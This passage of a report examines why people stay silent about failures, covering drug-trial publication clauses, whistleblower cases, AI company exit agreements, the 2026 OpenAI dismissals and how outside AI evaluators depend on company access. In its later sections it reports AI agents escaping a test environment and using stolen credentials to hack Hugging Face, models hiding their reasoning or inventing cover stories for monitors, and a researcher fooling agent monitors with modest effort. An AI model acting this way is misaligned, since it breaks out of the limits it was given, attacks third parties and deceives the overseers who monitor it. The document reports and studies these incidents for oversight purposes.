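A second survey from 2026 covered people who use AI at work. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes research by Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, in which 28% of employees had seen an AI tool produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting such behaviour internally because they feared retaliation. These figures can't be combined into a share of failures that went unreported, because the people who felt unsafe may never have seen a failure, and those who had seen one may have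 reported it anyway.

Few of these employees work for the company that made the tool, so their fear must usually have another source. They may worry about criticising software that their own boss chose, or about admitting that they used it. These worries complicate the suggestion from experiments on software projects that people find it easier to report a problem when an outside vendor is at fault.

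### What contracts allow companies to forbid

Universities negotiate many research contracts on behalf of their scientists. In 2004 Michelle Mello, Brian Clarridge and David Studdert asked 122 American medical schools which terms they would accept from companies that sponsor clinical trials, and 107 took part. About 85% said they would not approve a contract that let the sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish the results, but half would let the sponsor write the first draft.

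These answers describe what administrators said they would sign. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined trial documents. Six research ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada gave the researchers full access to the protocols, or detailed plans, of trials they had approved between 2000 and 2003. Companies had paid for or supported 647 of these trials. The researchers did not ask the companies for permission, because companies with the most to hide might have refused.

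Of the 647 protocols, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and 393 of those (86%) gave the company the right to block a paper or at least to review it first. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count blocking and reviewing separately, but the wording was often too vague. The 86% is therefore compatible with the medical schools' answers, since it may include companies that had 30 days to comment but no veto. An earlier Danish study of 88 trials found that the sponsor could have prevented publication in half of them.

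When a company was formally responsible for the trial, 92% of the agreements gave it a right to review or block papers, compared with 26% when academics were responsible and a company only helped, for example by supplying the drug. Universities might be able to secure similar freedom to publish if they keep responsibility for studies for which an AI company provides free computing.

Kasenda and colleagues then looked for the journal article that came out of each trial and checked what it told readers about the agreement.

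| Agreement in the protocol | Trials | Published | Article mentioned the company's rights | Article suggested authors were free | Article didn't mention an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company could review or block papers | 393 | 240 | 45 | 18 | 177 |
| No constraints | 39 | 28 | 1 | 7 | 20 |

In 25 articles, the authors' statement suggested that they had been free to publish, but in 18 of these (72%) the protocol gave the company a right to review or block the paper. Some authors may have meant that the company never used its rights, which would be true but would omit that the existence of those rights might have led them to censor themselves. Company employees also co-authored two-thirds of all the articles, so a company could influence the text without invoking any contract.

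Some restrictions have a good reason. Kasenda and colleagues accept that a company may delay publication while it applies for a patent, or stop one hospital from publishing its part of a larger trial before the main results appear, but they argue that such restrictions should have a time limit. Their evidence is old, and journals have since demanded more openness, so it is a poor guide to how common these clauses are in drug trials today.

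AI companies' public terms vary more in form. OpenAI's confidentiality rules for bounty hunters resemble the strictest trial agreements. Other terms would not appear in a count of publication clauses. In 2024, OpenAI reserved the right to end early access without notice, and Anthropic can refuse research credits without giving a reason. These terms could discourage a researcher who needs continued access as much as a right of review would.

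A study like Kasenda's would be harder to do in AI. Ethics committees keep the protocols of drug trials because the trials involve patients, but a team that tests a chatbot with written prompts often doesn't need a committee's approval. In that case, the company and the evaluator may be the only ones with a copy of their agreement. Researchers might be able to get some contracts from public universities under freedom-of-information laws, but that sample would leave out private evaluation firms, which do much of the testing before a model's release.

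### Silence that no contract requires

The trials without constraints give a rough idea of how much would stay unpublished if companies gave up their rights. Of those 39 trials, 11 (28%) never appeared in a journal, compared with 39% of trials with a restrictive agreement. If the agreements caused the entire gap, removing them would have brought about a quarter of the missing trials into print.

With only 39 unconstrained trials, the gap could be due to chance. An unpublished trial also doesn't always have a hidden result, since some recruit too few patients to be worth writing up. Kasenda and colleagues did not ask the investigators whether a company had used its rights, so they could not estimate how much the agreements affected what got published. Still, the figures suggest that removing a clause that restricts publication does not guarantee that the results will be published.

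Employees may also stay silent because they misunderstand what they signed. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, a 2025 paper, examines the use of outside reviewers to check whether AI companies follow their own safety rules. It warns that employees might worry that talking to a reviewer, even one the company invited, would breach their confidentiality agreements. It recommends that managers explain exactly what these agreements cover and what employees should tell reviewers. A lawyer could write this explanation in a page, though a company that benefits from the confusion might not want to provide it.

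Clearly explaining to employees that they may speak would do less to counter financial motives, because employees with shares can know this and still prefer that nobody does. The same paper cites evidence that people are more inclined to be dishonest as a group when the whole group shares the reward, and it suggests that a higher company valuation could be such a reward.

### Who answers, and whether they tell the truth

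Surveys can greatly overstate or understate silence, depending on who replies. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 employees have kept quiet about a failure. If those 300 are angry about it, 40% of them might answer a survey, compared with 20% of their colleagues. Then 120 of the 260 replies, or 46%, would come from people who had kept quiet. If the 300 are frightened, the response rates might be reversed, and only 60 of the 340 replies, or 18%, would come from them. The true share is 30% in both cases, and surveying a company ten times as large would not improve either estimate if the response rates stayed the same.

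People who seriously distrust a survey's anonymity can ignore the invitation, so candid answers from those who take part may overstate how much people trust it. In *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a survey of the AI community, only 39 of 796 participants (about 5%) declined to name their employer, which the paper interprets as overall trust in the survey's anonymity. Those who withheld details about their identity answered differently from everyone else, and the paper suggests that some may have taken part mainly for the prize draw.

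People who do answer a survey may not describe themselves accurately. Questions about what they have done are more reliable than questions about what they would do, which students in the sensory-deprivation experiment predicted badly. But questions about motives are still unreliable. An evaluator who sincerely decided that a worrying result needed one more test will not report hiding it out of fear.

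Statisticians have a survey method that partly overcomes employees' fear of admitting they have withheld a failure. Each employee privately tosses a coin before answering whether they have ever done so. Those who get heads say yes regardless, and those who get tails answer truthfully. If 600 out of 1,000 people say yes, about 500 of them said it because they got heads. The other 100 are among the roughly 500 who got tails, so about 20% of employees have withheld a failure. A yes doesn't show that a particular person withheld one, because that person may have got heads. The method also widens the margin of error, to about 6 percentage points either way in this example, compared with about 2.5 if everyone had answered a direct question honestly.

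Using a coin flip to disguise individual answers doesn't get employees to take the survey, but a company could set aside half an hour of working time for it and have an outside body collect the answers. Asking about events rather than motives would help with employees who have persuaded themselves to doubt a bad result. An employee who would deny hiding anything might still agree that they saw a test result that broke one of the company's stated limits, and that the published report left it out.

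## Cases of scientists and employees who spoke out

A case history, unlike a survey or a contract, can trace one witness's experience from the finding to its consequences. But nearly all case histories are about people who spoke out, and speaking out is unusual.

### What collections of cases can measure

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. The typical whistleblower was well educated, in their forties and doing well at a large organisation. At least 90% were insiders, and about 80% of these were mid-level employees or executives.

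The lower figure in each range below includes only the clear cases, and the upper figure also includes every case with missing evidence.

| What Beri and Baker looked for | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| A moral motive | 87–100% |
| A grudge | 33–63% |
| A financial motive | 27% |
| Fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Fear of losing social standing | 47–77% |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
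| Worry about harming the organisation | 7–17% |
| Actual retaliation | 57–67% |
| Damage to the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |

Worry about harming the organisation, the closest of these to loyalty, looks unimportant, perhaps because the sample includes only whistleblowers and so excludes anyone whom loyalty silenced. Suppose 500 witnesses hesitate mainly out of fear and another 500 mainly out of loyalty, and 10% of the fearful speak but 1% of the loyal. Five of the 55 who speak (9%) would have hesitated mainly out of loyalty, even though it was the main obstacle for half of the witnesses.

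The retaliation figure could be too high, because a dismissal makes a case more newsworthy, or too low, because witnesses who expected the worst treatment may have kept quiet. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they sampled only famous cases in which the report succeeded. They tried to compensate by collecting information about colleagues who knew but said nothing, but found too little to release as data.

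Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported it to someone outside. Many companies therefore had a chance to deal with the problem privately.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) avoided part of the selection problem by starting with frauds instead of whistleblowers. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* they identified who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

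This sample, too, omits frauds that nobody exposed. Fraud is also a crime, whereas an AI company might not be breaking any law by selling a chatbot that performs worse than advertised. An employee who reveals the chatbot's poor performance has a weaker claim to legal protection and little chance of a reward.

### Betty Dong and the thyroid drug

In 1987 Flint Laboratories, which made the thyroid drug Synthroid, agreed to fund a study by Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco. She was to compare Synthroid with three cheaper versions of the same hormone. The contract she signed barred her from publishing the results without the company's written consent.

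By the end of 1990 she had found that the four products were equivalent, so patients could save money by switching. This contradicted the main argument for paying more for Synthroid. Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next few years attacking the study. It complained to university officials that the study used flawed methods and breached research ethics, but the university investigated and found only minor problems.

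*JAMA*, a leading medical journal, accepted Dong's paper in late 1994. In January 1995, less than two weeks before its planned publication, she withdrew it because Boots was threatening to sue. The university's lawyers had told the researchers that the university would not help defend them. Gilbert Mayor, who worked for Boots, then published his own analysis of her data in a journal he helped edit, and reached the opposite conclusion. Boots's president, Carter Eckert, said he had stopped a flawed study that would have put patients at risk.

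*The Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1996. Knoll, which by then owned the drug, dropped its opposition, and *JAMA* published the paper in April 1997. Knoll later paid more than $100 million to settle claims from patients and insurers. Dong and her colleagues had estimated that switching to the cheaper versions could save Americans $356 million a year. At that rate, the 27-month delay in publication would have cost them about $800 million, assuming everyone would otherwise have switched immediately.

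Dong wrote the paper, got it through peer review and withdrew it only when she faced a lawsuit alone. She did not keep quiet out of gratitude to her sponsor. The university could have borne the legal risk much more easily than seven researchers could, so its decision not to defend them probably mattered as much as the contract. A university that accepts computing credits from an AI company could decide in advance whether it will defend a researcher whom the company sues.

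### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, was testing deferiprone, a pill that removes the excess iron that regular blood transfusions leave in the body. Apotex, a Canadian drug company, began co-sponsoring her research in 1993. One of her contracts let the company control what she disclosed during the trial and for a year afterwards.

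In 1996 Olivieri concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients, which could leave them with dangerous amounts of iron. The hospital's research ethics board told her to inform the participants. Apotex disputed her reading of the data, ended the trials and warned her of legal action if she told anyone about the risk. She told her patients and the regulators anyway. In 1997 she identified what she believed was a second danger, scarring of the liver, and published her findings in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 1998.

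Olivieri's institutions gave her little effective support. The University of Toronto was discussing a multimillion-dollar donation from Apotex at the time, which gave it a reason to avoid a quarrel with the company, though the timing doesn't prove that the money influenced its conduct. Gideon Koren, a colleague who had worked on the trials with her, sent anonymous abusive letters about her and her supporters. He denied it until DNA evidence identified him. In January 1999 the hospital removed her as head of her programme. Within weeks, after foreign experts intervened, it reached an agreement with her.

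An independent inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers vindicated Olivieri in 2001, and so did Ontario's medical regulator. Her litigation with Apotex nevertheless lasted more than a decade.

It is less clear whether Olivieri was right about the drug. Apotex maintained that deferiprone was safe and effective, and a 2002 study of liver biopsies by Ian Wanless and colleagues found no progressive scarring. European regulators licensed the drug in 1999, and American regulators did so in 2011 for patients whose other treatment was inadequate. But the patients in the trial had to decide in 1996 whether to keep taking it, and they could not decide sensibly without knowing that their doctor suspected a risk. Doubt about the finding was a poor reason to withhold it from them, since it could have been described as uncertain.

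The ethics board's instruction made it easier for Olivieri to justify breaking her contract with the sponsor. Few people who find a failure in a chatbot have a similar instruction from someone other than the sponsor.

### Gebru at Google and Jones at Microsoft

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. She and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and their tendency to reproduce prejudices in their training text. Google was building such models and using them in its search engine. According to AIWI, Gebru's manager had approved the paper before executives blocked its publication.

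Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked who had made the decision and why, and said that without answers she would work out a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored recent work on reducing the problems it described, and that it had been submitted too late for the usual two-week internal review. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, later apologised for the distrust her departure had caused.

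About 7,000 people signed a letter of protest. The paper appeared at an academic conference in 2021 after the conference's reviewers accepted it, so Google's complaint about quality is a weak explanation for blocking it. Google might still have allowed publication if Gebru had revised the paper, as Dean's criticisms implied, but no outsider can now test that.

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, criticised a product he did not work on. In late 2023 he found what he believed was a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, which also powered Microsoft's Copilot Designer. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. When he got no useful response, he posted an open letter online, then deleted it after Microsoft's lawyers told him to. He then wrote to members of Congress. In March 2024 he also wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency,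 and to Microsoft's board, reporting that Copilot Designer produced violent and sexualised images even for innocuous requests.

Microsoft answered that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had internal channels for reporting them. OpenAI said that it had investigated Jones's report and that his technique did not get past its safety systems. Microsoft kept the product on the market but changed some safety features and soon blocked several of the prompts Jones had used. Of the six named whistleblowers whom AIWI profiles, only Jones still works for the company concerned.

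AIWI reports that all six cases led to some change at the company, but this is weak evidence that speaking out usually works. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, did not ask the companies for their side, and hopes the stories will persuade more insiders to come forward. A report that the company ignored and that never reached a journalist would have had little chance of being included.

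### Exit agreements that nobody could mention

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. When he left, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts that he thought this would cost him his vested equity (shares he had already earned). Press estimates put its value at $1.7 million to $2 million, and he said it was about 85% of his family's net worth.

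Kokotajlo had no particular failure to reveal, but he made public the price of being able to criticise OpenAI. He wrote that he wanted to keep that ability but was "not sure what I'd want to say yet". He also remained bound by the confidentiality agreement from when he joined.

The agreements had no end date and prohibited signers from acknowledging that the agreements existed. This secrecy made it hard for departing employees to find each other, compare legal advice or refuse together, so each faced the volunteer's dilemma alone with a large sum at stake. According to an estimate posted on the forum LessWrong, more than 500 people may have signed. Outsiders who noticed that hardly any former employees criticised OpenAI could not have known that many had promised not to.

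Vox published an investigation on 17 May 2024. Within a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known the documents allowed it, but Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved the provisions. OpenAI told former staff that it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release people who had already signed them, unless the clause bound both sides. By AIWI's count, only five people have publicly confirmed their release, but others may have seen no reason to announce it.

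If OpenAI never took anyone's shares, the clause influenced employees only because they expected that it might. A researcher who searched for people OpenAI had punished would have found nobody and might have concluded that the agreements were harmless. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. It removed them and said it would not enforce the existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns.

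In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous ways to report concerns, support open criticism and not retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline". Google did not comment.

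Five senators wrote to Altman that summer. According to the text Senator Schatz's office published, they noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself.

### Departures over research on jobs

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, such as the jobs it could replace. At least two employees had left over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was data scientist Tom Cunningham, who wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the economic research team was in effect becoming the company's advocacy arm. The team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

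OpenAI told WIRED that the team did rigorous work that helped the public understand the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects but should also work on solutions, because it was itself putting AI into the world.

Gizmodo called this self-censorship in its headline, but if managers blocked the researchers' papers, it would be suppression. The reports don't include a specific finding that OpenAI held back, so they are better evidence of a disagreement about the team's purpose than of a hidden result.

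When Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, left in 2024, he said that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. A company's ordinary caution can delay or discourage unwelcome work even if no one intends to hide anything.

Resigning let both men speak more freely, but the company also lost two people who might have argued for publication. If critical researchers are more likely to leave, something like industrial selection can operate inside the company too.

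### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to examine internal records of the incident. On 12 September Altman endorsed giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. At the start of October OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

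OpenAI said on 1 October that Korbak, Wang and Balesni had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. They replied a week later with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety overseers. The table combines that letter with their social media posts.

| Person | Work | Reason OpenAI gave, by the person's account | The person's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
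| Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | Hugging Face investigation, and talks with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared the company's intellectual property |
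| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

Korbak said that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, without specifying what he had said or when, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. All three denied being the source of a 1 September article in *The Information* that reported concerns that OpenAI's new Astra model was harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

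On 9 October, OpenAI said it had acted "after a thorough investigation" and that the three researchers had broken clear policies, according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had made public, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The company also praised their willingness to challenge ideas. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that each had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

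Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three and cited the handling of information, that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak's job included dealing with METR. Wang admits that she opened an executive's email. OpenAI has not published the rules it says they broke or the evidence that they broke them. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face, which conflicts with what Korbak says his managers told him.

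The main disputes are whether the three broke any policy, how clear the policies were at the time, and why OpenAI reacted as it did. One of the allegations now circulating concerns a board-level memo. Korbak and his colleagues say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them before their dismissal. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, and he and Korbak repeated that charge in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* (Roose and Newton, 2026).

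Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak could have had a duty to talk to METR and still have told it something that OpenAI had not cleared, particularly if the rules were changing week by week. A company could also discover a real violation and punish it more harshly because the employee had become inconvenient. To decide between these possibilities, somebody would have to read the policies as they stood in August and September, the messages, and the records of how OpenAI had treated similar lapses by staff in other departments. OpenAI could show them to an independent investigator in confidence.

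Timing is the strongest circumstantial evidence for the researchers' account. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, points out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with outside evaluators. But Koch campaigns for whistleblowers, and the timing also fits OpenAI's account. An unprecedented investigation had just given outsiders an unusual amount of confidential material, so a violation was more likely to occur then and to be discovered. Wang's case also fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI was punishing contact with METR, since the reason she reports did not involve outsiders.

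None of the three has said that OpenAI dismissed them for publicly revealing a failure. By their own account, they were authorised to communicate with outsiders, and the dispute is about the limits of that authorisation. This makes the case particularly relevant to outside evaluators, who rely on staff like Korbak to tell them where to look.

Whichever account is right, other employees now have a reason to be more careful. They know that colleagues who worked closely with outside groups lost their jobs, but they don't know which actions the company considered unacceptable. Suppose an employee has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks a frank conversation with an evaluator carries a 1% risk of dismissal. The expected loss is $20,000, and the employee gains nothing personally from the conversation. If OpenAI published a clear rule, even a strict one, people could speak freely within it.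 Korbak and his colleagues asked for such a rule, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

The three reported that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but nobody has measured how many. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR, but in November the company announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on the company's models until independent oversight existed.

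### The turn to anonymous sources

Insiders who want to avoid what happened to Gebru or Korbak can talk to a journalist who promises not to name them. For *Anonymous Sources*, AIWI tracked 30 selected anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026 and classed 16 as AI safety cases. It says these outnumber all the named cases it documented across nearly a decade.

That comparison does not show that anonymity has become more common. AIWI chose the cases on both sides, many more people work in AI than a decade ago, and newspapers now cover the industry much more closely. AIWI also interprets "safety concern" broadly. The 16 include stories about delays in building data centres, the departure of xAI's founders and legal demands that OpenAI sent to its critics. Only about five mainly concern how a product behaved or how well it performed.

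Those five include some of the most consequential disclosures in AI. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a 200-page internal Meta document that permitted the company's chatbots to engage children in "sensual" conversations. AIWI attributes the leak to one anonymous employee. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and revised it. Forty-four state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. More than 30 current and former xAI workers said that users had requested sexual images of children and that the company's chatbot, Grok, had sometimes produced them.

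One anonymous source was enough at Meta because the document was itself evidence, so no one had to trust the person who supplied it. When sources offer only their recollections, readers need more sources. Eight people told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, and METR, which had tested OpenAI's models, corroborated the account.

Anonymity reduces the risk of speaking out, but it also keeps readers from learning relevant facts about the source, such as whether they have a grudge or work for a competitor. The journalist usually knows these facts and can take them into account, so readers have to rely on the journalist's judgment. Beri and Baker found that only four of their 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, which they attribute partly to their sample, since anonymous people rarely become famous.

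Two of those four later lost their anonymity, and AI may make sources easier to identify. In February 2026, according to AIWI, a source revealed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's internal messages, emails and documents. The team gave it news articles containing leaked information, and it searched for matching material and for employees who had access to it. A company has a legitimate interest in finding someone who sells its secrets to a rival, but the same tool would work equally well against someone who had revealed a danger. It would work best when only a few people had the leaked information, which is often the case with serious failures in unreleased models.

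Individual sources are harder to trace when there are many of them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. In tests, some models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

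An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It also said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Two dozen people are too few to show what "many employees" think, since Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 and some of the sources worked for neither company. The sources may also be the most worried, because people who consider a model safe have little reason to talk to a reporter. But with that many sources, it is unlikely that Mills was relaying one person's grievance, and neither company denied in its reply that the concern existed.

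The sources described failures in general terms, without naming the models or the tests, perhaps to keep their employers from identifying them. Officials who read Meta's document could ask the company about particular sentences. But readers of Mills's article learn only that something went wrong in a model that nobody outside the company can examine, and they cannot find out how often it happened or whether the company has fixed it.

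## AI evaluators who depend on companies for access

Outside evaluators could check what Mills's sources said about unreleased models only with help from the companies that make them. They need the model, often with its safeguards switched off, and records of its reasoning. They also need tokens, the units of text companies use to measure and charge for a model's work. Some need desks at the company's offices and staff who will answer questions, and commercial testing firms need fees. A company that dislikes an evaluator's report can withhold any of these next time.

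METR takes no payment from companies for its assessments, but it accepts access and tokens. It says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided these, and it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing one company's goodwill could therefore disrupt work other than evaluations of that company's models.

Access can also help evaluators find failures that they could not have found with an ordinary customer account. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR published this result, along with the more reassuring observation that Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it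 had also monitored their notes.

### METR's account of its own concessions

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together on whether the AI agents they use internally could start operating without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have done so on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

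Each company gave METR its most capable internal models and a lot of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information of its own METR could use in the public report. The companies had no right to approve the final text of the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

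The companies could, however, remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR explicitly mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not flag these removals. Losing one such detail may not matter, but losing ten may make the conclusion less convincing to readers.

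METR also explained why it had not pushed back more. It wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected both the design of the assessment and smaller judgments. It set a relatively high bar for disputing a removal and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. In some cases it left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

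A reader who commented on METR's summary concluded that METR had dropped unflattering claims to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that it needed those relationships more than the companies needed the evaluation. METR's wording only partly supports this. A careful evaluator would leave out any claim it couldn't defend, whoever the claim was about, so METR may have dropped these claims because it doubted them. The omissions would be more suspicious if METR had kept equally weak claims that flattered the companies, but METR doesn't say whether it did.

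METR's high bar for disputing removals is better evidence of social pressure, because METR was free to argue, had no doubts about the facts, and attributes its restraint to its relationships with the companies. Leaving out comparisons between companies may be the concession that harms the public most, because a customer or an official choosing between two companies' models would want to know which company had controlled its agents better.

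METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must reveal. An evaluator that made the same concessions without mentioning them would look more independent, so METR's frankness is not a reason to trust it less than other evaluators.

### The silent exit option

METR's agreements also contained what it calls a silent exit option. Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the assessment for any reason without METR announcing it. A company could therefore read METR's private findings about its agents and then withdraw. The public report names four participants, and readers cannot tell whether any others started and then left.

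Suppose ten companies begin such an assessment and three of them have a serious problem. If two of those three leave silently, the public report covers eight companies and describes a serious problem at one of them, or 12.5%, when the true share is 30%. If the evaluator announced that two unnamed companies had left, readers would at least know that the true share was between 10% and 30%. But only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so reporters might soon work out which ones had left.

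The option to withdraw can influence a report even if every company stays, because an evaluator who argues too hard over one removal risks losing all of that company's evidence. But METR was asking for more direct access and more editorial independence than companies had given outside evaluators before, and some might have refused to begin without that option.

METR cites the option as an example of how its working relationships affected the design. Social pressure therefore influenced METR when it wrote the rules. Afterwards, even an evaluator that felt no gratitude would have had to keep a departure secret, because it had promised to.

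### Six days inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let METR and Redwood send investigators to its offices. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists the investigators' report at 91 pages and OpenAI's at 37. The investigators did not see OpenAI's account before its release and did not check its claims.

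| Subject | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Two days planned, six in the end, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August |
| Dates in scope | 26 June to 13 July |
| Questions in scope | Seven, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages to each other and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
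| Main model involved | No access |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

The free tokens were worth about 400 times the credit that OpenAI offers a university group. But the investigators used them to read OpenAI's records, so the tokens were closer to a working expense than to a gift.

The limits on scope probably mattered more. Redwood Research lists what the investigation did not cover, including whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they kept compromising its own systems after 13 July. Both activities fell outside the agreed dates. In Ezell and Bucknall's terms, such limits control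 which information anyone generates.

Within the agreed scope, OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more access as the work went on. At first it supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues used their drafts to point out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search, and by then it had raised the rate at which they could use its models tenfold. Complaining therefore got them more access, the opposite of what an evaluator afraid of losing it would expect. But the drafts were private, and OpenAI might have reacted differently to a public complaint.

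OpenAI's right to remove information visibly affected the public report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim quotations in the public one to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. They stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

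The evaluators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. Readers can't compare the wording before and after, and a sponsor's influence is hardest to detect in a report's emphasis.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they were "consciously aware" that their work might discourage AI companies from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. They said this affected their judgment while they drafted and edited the report and negotiated over removals, but they stood by their substantive claims.

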